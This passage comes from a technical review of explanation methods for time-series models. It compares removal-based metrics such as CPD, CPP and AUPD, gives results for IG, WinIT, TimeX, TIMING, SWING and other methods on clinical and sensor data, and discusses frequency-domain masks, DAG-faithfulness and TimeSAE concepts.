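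On MIMIC-III with 50 removals, TIMING raised CPD from 0.342 to 0.366 with zeros and from 0.172 to 0.177 with averages. The first gain is close to its standard error of 0.021, and the second is below its standard error of 0.011. Holding random single observations instead of segments reached 0.354 with zeros, so segments account for about half of that gain. Across datasets, the improvement ranges from 1% on Freezer to 110% on Boiler, and the paper doesn't isolate what makes Boiler different. TIMING takes about 0.04 seconds per patient and needs no training.

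### Does CPD favour IG?

CPD depends on the order of removal as well as on which observations the map selects. Suppose three readings each add 1 to a total and three others each subtract 1. The model gives a fault a probability of 0.9 if the total is at least zero and 0.1 otherwise. All six readings have the same size of effect on the total, so no order is better than another:

| Order of removal | Probability of a fault | CPD |
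|---|---|---|
| Alternating, positive first | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 9.6 |
| All positive, then all negative | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 3.2 |

The alternating order scores three times as high only because it keeps pushing the prediction across the threshold. A map could gain CPD this way without identifying more important readings. In CPD's defense, each swing is a real response by the model, and the order makes no difference if the effects are additive. The example also uses an extreme threshold, and the gap would be smaller with a smoother model.

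The replacement value gives IG a more direct advantage. Suppose the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one observation. With a zero baseline, an observation's IG score is then exactly the change caused by setting it to zero, so ranking by the size of these scores gives the highest possible CPD for any K. Both IG and the test also miss the importance of readings that are already zero, because replacing zero with zero can't change the prediction. A method that correctly highlighted such a reading would use up one of its removals without increasing its CPD.

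The best evidence against this objection comes from using averages as the replacement values, which then no longer match IG's baseline on MIMIC-III, PAM or Boiler. IG still has a higher CPD than Extrmask and TimeX++ on all three datasets (on MIMIC-III, 0.243 against 0.154 and 0.017), so the match between baseline and replacement can't explain the whole gap.

Removing single readings also creates unrealistic inputs, such as a heart rate that drops to zero for one hour between two readings of 80. Such a test may suit gradients better than WinIT, because gradients measure sensitivity to changes in individual observations, while WinIT is designed to find information that persists over several readings. Removing many readings at once can produce unrealistic inputs too, and it lets opposing effects cancel out. CPD solves the cancellation problem, but it doesn't settle which values should replace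 the removed readings.

### Explaining changes in a patient's risk

*Delta-XAI*, whose authors include all three who proposed TIMING, applies CPD to online monitoring. It explains why a prediction changed between two times by treating the difference as a new model:

$$g=f(\text{window ending at }T_2)-f(\text{window ending at }T_1)$$

In the main tests, T₂ is one step after T₁. An explanation method can then score the readings by their effect on g, such as a rise in sepsis risk from 10% to 50%.

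The paper criticises zeros as a replacement. It measured how unrealistic the altered series were by the error of a generative model, using one set of maps for MIMIC-III. The error was 0.840 with zeros, 0.222 with averages and 0.093 with forward-filling, which repeats the previous value. The CPD was 28.12, 14.85 and 12.98 respectively, so zeros more than doubled the apparent effect of the same readings. (The paper multiplies its CPD and CPP scores by 1,000.)

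With forward-filling, the comparison between IG and the newer methods comes out differently on the paper's two clinical tasks. One predicts death within 24 hours from MIMIC-III data, which the paper calls decompensation, and the other predicts sepsis within 12 hours from PhysioNet 2019 data. The explained model is an LSTM, and each test removes 50 readings:

| Method | MIMIC-III: CPD | MIMIC-III: CPP | PhysioNet: CPD | PhysioNet: CPP |
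|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 3.10 | 2.27 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 1.86 | 3.88 |
| TimeX | 16.99 | 50.34 | 0.74 | 5.33 |
| Extrmask | 16.66 | 29.91 | 1.16 | 4.04 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
| GradientSHAP | 13.73 | 32.97 | 1.60 | 3.48 |
| DeepLIFT | 13.58 | 35.96 | 2.72 | 3.06 |
| IG | 13.42 | 33.55 | 2.68 | 3.19 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 1.69 | 4.98 |
| TimeX++ | 11.12 | 34.21 | 1.76 | 3.99 |

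On MIMIC-III, WinIT, TimeX and Extrmask all have a higher CPD than IG. WinIT also has a lower CPP, so it beats IG on both measures. On PhysioNet, IG beats all three on both measures. The ranking also depends on the network being explained. On MIMIC-III, IG scores higher than WinIT with a convolutional network (28.68 against 23.15) but slightly lower with a transformer (16.33 against 17.20). The paper's introduction states that gradient methods such as IG typically outperform recent alternatives, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

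*Delta-XAI* had to adapt TimeX and TimeX++, so their rows need some caution. It trained TimeX to match differences between the embeddings of two windows. It describes the same change for TimeX++, but its description includes a surrogate that the published TimeX++ doesn't have.

A more basic problem is that every method except SWING has a higher CPP than CPD on both datasets, meaning that the 50 readings with the lowest scores moved the prediction more than the 50 with the highest. On MIMIC-III, for example, IG's lowest-scored readings had two and a half times the effect of its highest-scored ones. The tables don't include a random ordering, which would help show whether the maps or the test is at fault.

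For IG, a likely cause is that it compares each reading with a baseline of zero, while forward-filling replaces the reading with the previous one. Suppose a scaled heart rate stays at 2 for several hours. IG may give the latest reading a high score because it is far from zero, but forward-filling replaces 2 with 2 and changes nothing. If the heart rate instead falls from 2 to 0, IG gives the new reading a score of zero, but forward-filling raises it back to 2, which may change the prediction considerably.

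SWING, the paper's new method, avoids this mismatch. It calculates gradients along a path through the patient's earlier windows, starting from the previous window. This compares each reading with the one before it, as the forward-filling test does. The design is sensible for explaining changes, and its path stays closer to real data than one made of scaled-down copies of the series. But it also gives SWING much the same advantage under forward-filling that IG has under zeros, so SWING's lead is weak evidence that its maps would be better under a different replacement.

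### When a high CPD is misleading

*Delta-XAI* also criticises CPD for ignoring the order of the scores within the top K and the differences in their size. It adds AUPD, the average CPD over all smaller numbers of removals. AUPD is close to CPD when the first few removals cause most of the effect, and much lower when the last few do. The paper also measures the correlation between the scores and the changes that removals cause.

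The Delayed Spike results show why these additions matter. WinIT recovered the spike almost perfectly in the tests by Leung and colleagues. In the new test, it has the highest CPD of the six methods, 427 against 291 for IG. But its AUPD is only 115, against 247 for IG, so most of the effect came late in the 50 removals. Its correlation is −0.02, and its CPP is 398, against 13 for IG, so removing its lowest-scored readings moved the prediction almost as much as removing its highest-scored ones.

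WinIT's negative scores may be responsible. A strongly negative score can mark an influential reading, but it comes last in a ranking from high to low. The paper ignores the signs of directional scores but doesn't specify whether it does so for WinIT. Whatever the reason, a comparison based only on CPD would have put WinIT first.

TIMING has a similar problem on this dataset, with a CPD of 327 but a CPP of 261. It also has a lower CPD than IG on Switch-Feature (418 against 464) and on Activity, a set of body-sensor recordings (13.8 against 19.8). Holding segments in place therefore does not reliably improve on IG when the task is to explain changes.

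### Other ways to avoid cancellation

Pandey and colleagues keep opposing effects from cancelling by testing positive and negative scores separately, instead of summing absolute changes. They remove the 2% or 5% of time steps with the most negative scores and expect the probability of the predicted class to rise. This checks whether the scores have the right sign, which CPD doesn't measure. In the patient example, a map that marked the healthy blood pressure as a sign of danger would have the same CPD as a correct one but would fail this test. The test doesn't work for unsigned methods such as TimeX.

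For positive scores, Pandey and colleagues keep only the highest-ranked time steps and retrain the model. Retraining reduces the problem of unrealistic inputs, because the new model learns from incomplete series. But it measures how useful those time steps are to the new model, and the original model may have relied on different ones.

A test on forecasting models gives IG some support outside the group that proposed CPD. *NVExplain* (2026) replaces the highest-ranked past values with averages and scores each method by a pass rate based on the relative change in the forecast. The pass rates were as follows:

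| Dataset | IG | TimeSHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 83.8% | 99.1% | 13.9% |
| Exchange | 83.8% | 67.6% | 17.3% |
| ILI | 76.1% | 44.4% | 17.0% |
| Weather | 48.5% | 64.8% | 7.4% |

IG scores far above the random order on all four datasets and beats TimeSHAP on two of them. This test replaces all the selected values at once, so IG can do well without CPD's step-by-step sum. The test doesn't compare IG with WinIT, TimeX or TimeX++.

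## What can a map of important time points fail to show?

Even a map that highlights exactly the right observations may not explain the prediction to a user. The evidence may be a rhythm with no particular location, or one observation may matter only because it predicts another. The map also doesn't describe the pattern the model found in a highlighted stretch.

### Rhythms that fill the whole series

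Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a small network by hand so that they would know exactly how it works. It separates slow waves of about 1 cycle per second (1 Hz) from fast ones of about 4 Hz. It has two filters, one that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one that passes those above. The network sets the negative part of each filter's output to zero and averages the result over time. A slow wave of amplitude 1 that passes its filter unchanged therefore gives an output of 1/π, or about 0.32, while the other output stays near zero.

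IG spreads this 0.32 over the whole series in a pattern that repeats with every cycle. The map is correct, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the network measures frequency. IG also gives no credit to the points where the wave crosses the zero baseline, although their spacing reveals the frequency as well as the spacing of the peaks does. Masks have a different problem if a classifier can recognise a 4 Hz wave from one cycle. Any quarter of a second is then sufficient and no particular one is necessary, so it means little which one the mask keeps.

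Kechris and colleagues solve this by changing what IG scores. A transform T, such as the Fourier transform, converts the series x into components z, and its inverse converts them back. Placing the inverse in front of the model f gives a function of the components, to which IG applies as usual:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z)=(z_i-\hat z_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial (f\circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here ẑ is the transformed baseline. Fourier components are complex numbers, so Kechris and colleagues derive a complex-valued version of the formula that keeps the completeness property. In the example, the score goes to the 1 Hz component. Only the units of the explanation have changed, while the model and its prediction are the same.

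### Masks over frequency bands

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, learn a mask over frequencies instead of time steps. Their method passes the series through L filters, each of which keeps one band of frequencies, and adds the bands back together with weights:

$$x^M=\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l\,(h_l * x)$$

The term h<sub>l</sub> ∗ x is the part of the series in band l, and m<sub>l</sub> is its weight, between 0 and 1. With 16 equal bands between 0 and 32 Hz, for example, a mask could keep only the activity between 12 and 14 Hz. FLEXtime fits the weights to each series by gradient descent, using two losses. The first keeps the prediction close to the original one. The second is max(Σm<sub>l</sub>/L − r, 0), where r is usually between 0.05 and 0.15. It penalises the mask until the average weight falls to r, so it enforces sparsity directly, unlike the penalty in TimeX and TimeX++.

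Removing frequencies in bands also disrupts the signal less. Brüsch and colleagues kept only 124 to 130 Hz of a spoken digit by setting all other Fourier components to zero, which produced ripples in the first 2,800 samples. A smooth filter for the same band avoided the ripples.

On synthetic data with known frequencies, FLEXtime had an AUPRC of 0.90, against 0.62 for IG and 0.10 for a version of Dynamask adapted to the frequency domain. FreqRISE, an earlier method that averages the effects of many random frequency masks, reached 0.94, which was not significantly different from FLEXtime's score. On five real classification tasks, Brüsch and colleagues kept the top 10% of frequency components and measured the probability of the true class. FLEXtime had the best average rank, 2.2, followed by FreqRISE with 3.0.

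These tests compare ways of explaining a model by frequency. They leave out TimeX, TimeX++ and the ordinary time-domain Dynamask, so they can't show how much a user gains by switching from time-based to frequency-based explanations.

In a case study on brain recordings from sleeping people, the average map for N2, a stage of light sleep, had peaks near 3 and 13 Hz. The 13 Hz peak matches sleep spindles, bursts of activity at 12 to 14 Hz that help define this stage. The map for deep sleep had a large peak near 2 Hz, as expected from its slow waves. IG produced similar peaks when it scored frequencies, which suggests that scoring frequencies instead of time steps mattered more than the choice of method. A sleep specialist could use such a map far more easily than one that highlights scattered time steps.

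Agreement with textbooks doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model, though. Brüsch and colleagues tested this more directly on a recording of the spoken digit six, where FLEXtime had highlighted high frequencies that other methods mostly missed. The model still recognised the digit when given only those frequencies.

### Combining time and frequency

FLEXtime gives no information about time, which its authors acknowledge as a limitation. It can show that activity at 13 Hz mattered, but not when the spindle occurred. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, address this with a method called XACT. It first converts the series into a grid, for example a spectrogram, which divides the recording into short frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then learns a mask M over the grid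 and converts the result back:

$$x^M=g^{-1}\bigl(g(x)\odot M\bigr)$$

Here g is the transform, which can also be one of two wavelet transforms. The wavelet transforms use short time spans for high frequencies and long ones for low frequencies. The loss has the same two parts as FLEXtime's, plus a penalty on jumps between neighbouring cells in either direction. An optional penalty discourages highlighting cells that contain almost no signal.

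The main test imitates telephone keypads, where each key produces two tones at once. In each synthetic recording, the two tones of one key occupy one of ten time frames, and up to four irrelevant frequencies appear at random times. Even a perfect time map would mark the correct frame without showing which frequencies in it identify the key. XACT's two highest-scored cells were correct 97.0% of the time on average, compared with 93.3% for FreqRISE and 83.6% for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. The data suit a grid unusually well because each tone fits exactly into one cell.

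On real recordings the results are mixed. Frehr and colleagues added cells in order of importance and averaged the probability of the true class. On spectrograms of sleep data, this score was 0.923 for FreqRISE, 0.755 for LRP and 0.717 for XACT, even though they had chosen XACT's settings to maximise it. But the partial recordings built from FreqRISE's map reached a true-class probability of 0.95, while the model classifies only 80% of complete recordings correctly. Frehr and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such a score. The selected cells may form a recording that is more typical of its class than the original. XACT's maps are easier to read because they concentrate on fewer cells. The comparison again leaves out TimeX, TimeX++ and Dynamask, and it also leaves out FLEXtime.

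A time-domain mask can show the rhythm of separate events, but not of a continuous wave. TimeX, for example, recovers the spikes in FreqShapes well, so a reader can measure whether they are 10 or 17 steps apart.

Researchers can also put an inverse transform in front of the model and train a mask on frequencies, as FLEXtime does. TimeX++ could in principle do the same, but its penalty on jumps in the mask would need to change, because a good frequency mask may have several separate parts. For example, a voice at 125 Hz also has energy at 250 Hz and other multiples. WinIT would be harder to adapt, because its generator predicts later values from earlier ones and frequencies have no time order. The frequency version of Dynamask did poorly, so a method that works on time points may not work on frequencies.

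### Direct and indirect influence

An observation can affect a forecast directly or only through its relation to other observations. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) argues that standard importance scores mix up these two effects. It covers global explanations, which average scores over a whole dataset to describe a forecasting model's general behaviour.

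The paper represents that behaviour as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of arrows that never form a loop. An input has an arrow to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that input once all the other inputs and forecasts are known. Averaged importance scores give a second graph, with an arrow from every input that scores above some threshold. The explanation is DAG-faithful if both graphs encode the same conditional independencies, meaning that the same inputs become irrelevant in both once the rest are known.

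To see what can go wrong, suppose two models are given yesterday's temperature, x₁, and today's, x₂, and forecast tomorrow's, y. All three are measured as differences from the average. Today's temperature is half of yesterday's plus random noise. Model A forecasts y = x₂, and model B forecasts y = x₂ − x₁, so only B uses yesterday's temperature.

Suppose a method scores x₁ by how much knowing it alone changes the expected forecast. When x₁ is unknown, the expected forecast is 0 for both models. If x₁ is 2, the expected value of x₂ is 1, so the expected forecast is 1 for model A and 1 − 2 = −1 for model B. The change has the same size in both models, and this is true for every value of x₁. Averaging the sizes over many days gives x₁ the same global score in both models, and no threshold can separate them. The score doesn't show that model A gets all its information about yesterday through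 today's temperature.

To avoid such errors, the paper requires that an input score zero if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known, and that scores depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data.

### How far the argument reaches

The proof covers averages of unsigned scores, so it applies to global explanations. For a single day with x₁ = 2, signed scores would distinguish the models, since they would be 1 for model A and −1 for model B. But model A would still have a nonzero score for an input it never uses, so the same confusion can affect explanations of single predictions.

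Shapley values show that the calculation matters more than the format. For model A with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, each input gets 0.5 if missing inputs take their expected values given those present. If the calculation treats the inputs as independent, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, which is correct by the paper's standard. According to the paper's theorem, both versions fail on such a chain, but KernelSHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.00 in the paper's own experiment, which contradicts the theorem.

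The argument does apply to WinIT's difference score. WinIT can treat a reading as important solely because it predicts later ones, as in the heart-rate example, which is an error under the first condition. In the paper's experiment, Dynamask was the only method that gave the right result in all three test cases, but one of those results depended on a score of 0.01. The paper doesn't test TimeX or TimeX++.

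The definition of an arrow also has trouble with redundant information. If today's temperature were always half of yesterday's, either one would determine the other. Neither would add anything once the other was known, so neither should have an arrow, even though the forecast depends on the temperature. The paper discusses this case but still draws an arrow from x₂. Neighbouring ECG values are almost as redundant, so a strict test of what each observation adds could miss the QRS complex.

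A defender of ordinary maps could also point out that the paper's proposed replacement, a "transition tensor", is just an attribution map when the model has a single output. The tensor has a score for each combination of input variable, time step and forecast variable. The paper also leaves open how to compute scores that meet both conditions. Until someone solves that, a practical alternative is to publish two maps. The first would show the effect of changing an observation while the others stay fixed, and the second would show how much information the observation carries about the prediction. For x₁ in model A on the day in the example, the maps would show 0 and 1, which makes the indirect influence visible.

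### From locations to patterns

A map can highlight the QRS complex without showing whether the model responded to its height, width or slope. Oublal and colleagues introduced TimeSAE in January 2026 to describe the pattern itself. TimeSAE uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each series from a small selection of learned patterns called concepts.

An encoder first turns the series x into a list of concept strengths, c. Each concept has its own threshold, and the encoder sets any strength below it to zero. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a strength of 0.2 becomes 0 and a strength of 0.8 stays at 0.8. The list is about one and a half times as long as the series, so a heartbeat of 140 values has about 210 possible concepts, most of which should be inactive. A decoder then turns the active concepts into a new series, x̃, and the explained model f runs on it. The training loss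 is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert^2+\eta\lVert c\rVert_0+\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde x)\rVert^2+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{cc}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{cf}$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second counts the active concepts, and the third keeps the model's output the same. L<sub>cc</sub> prepares the explainer for unfamiliar data by combining concepts in new ways, decoding them and checking that the encoder can recover them. L<sub>cf</sub> encourages the same change to a concept to affect the model's output similarly in different series.

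A user can switch off one concept, decode the rest and see how the prediction changes. The decoder also produces a mask over time steps, which allows a comparison with TimeX. But the concepts have no names, so to link them to a term such as "wide QRS complex", someone has to collect examples with and without that feature and train a classifier on the concept strengths.

In the most relevant test, Oublal and colleagues made 200 changes to known properties of FreqShapes, such as the shape or frequency of the signal. They compared the effect of making each change directly with that of making it through the concepts. The rank correlation was 0.94, so the concepts gave a good indication of which changes mattered most to the model.

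TimeX's landmarks provide simpler information than concepts do, showing which other series have a similar explanation. Each landmark represents a whole explanation, whereas one series can combine several concepts. TimeX also has no decoder that could remove a landmark's pattern from a heartbeat to test its effect. However, a landmark leads the user to real heartbeats, while a decoded concept may be a shape that never occurs alone. Like ShapeX's shapelets, some concepts may also describe patterns that the model ignores, because TimeSAE learns concepts partly by reconstructing the data. Oublal and colleagues compare TimeSAE with TimeX's maps but not with its landmarks, so it remains unclear whether people understand concepts or landmarks better.

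A time map may be enough for many purposes. A cardiologist who sees a highlighted QRS complex can see its shape in the trace and compare it with the examples around a landmark. Concepts are more useful when experts don't already know which patterns to look for.

### Explanations on shifted data

An explainer trained on one set of recordings may work less well on another. Oublal and colleagues trained explainers on ETTh1, the electricity-transformer data, and tested them both on held-out data from the same source and on ETTh2, which comes from a different region. They report AUPRC and a removal score, the squared change in the model's output after removing the relevant components:

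| Method | AUPRC: ETTh1 | AUPRC: ETTh2 | Removal score: ETTh1 | Removal score: ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSAE | 0.741 | 0.641 | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| TimeX++ | 0.719 | 0.628 | 1.78 | 1.73 |
| TimeX | 0.702 | 0.611 | 1.71 | 1.66 |
| IG | 0.418 | 0.388 | 1.36 | 1.28 |

TimeSAE leads throughout, but its AUPRC falls by 0.100, slightly more than the 0.091 for TimeX and TimeX++. By this measure, the result contradicts the paper's claim that TimeSAE loses much less under a shift. Its removal score does fall less, by 0.03 compared with 0.05. On four other shifts, including one from weather to electricity data, TimeSAE's AUPRC is 0.010 to 0.018 higher than that of TimeX++, but these gaps are smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.035.

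The paper also doesn't explain how it obtained a ground truth for forecasts of real electricity data, so it is unclear what the AUPRC values measure. It doesn't explain how it computed the removal score for TimeX and IG either, which have no concepts to switch off.

The figures need checking. An appendix gives TimeX an AUPRC of 0.416 on ETTh1 instead of 0.702, and this falls only to 0.401 on ETTh2. Another table compares how well eight methods explain a transformer on several datasets. Every method's score on PAM, the body-sensor data, is 1.05 times its score on the ECG data after rounding, and its score on ETTh2 is 0.88 times its ECG score, to within 0.001. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such constant ratios, so these scores shouldn't count as evidence for TimeSAE until someone explains or reproduces them.

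Time-domain methods also have ways to cope with new data. IG and Dynamask compute each explanation from scratch, so they have no trained explainer that could become outdated. TimeX and TimeX++ learn from the explained model's outputs, so a user could retrain them on new recordings without collecting labels. A map that changes on new data isn't necessarily worse, because the explained model may rely on different observations there. A useful test would therefore alter the highlighted observations in the shifted data and measure how the model's output changes.
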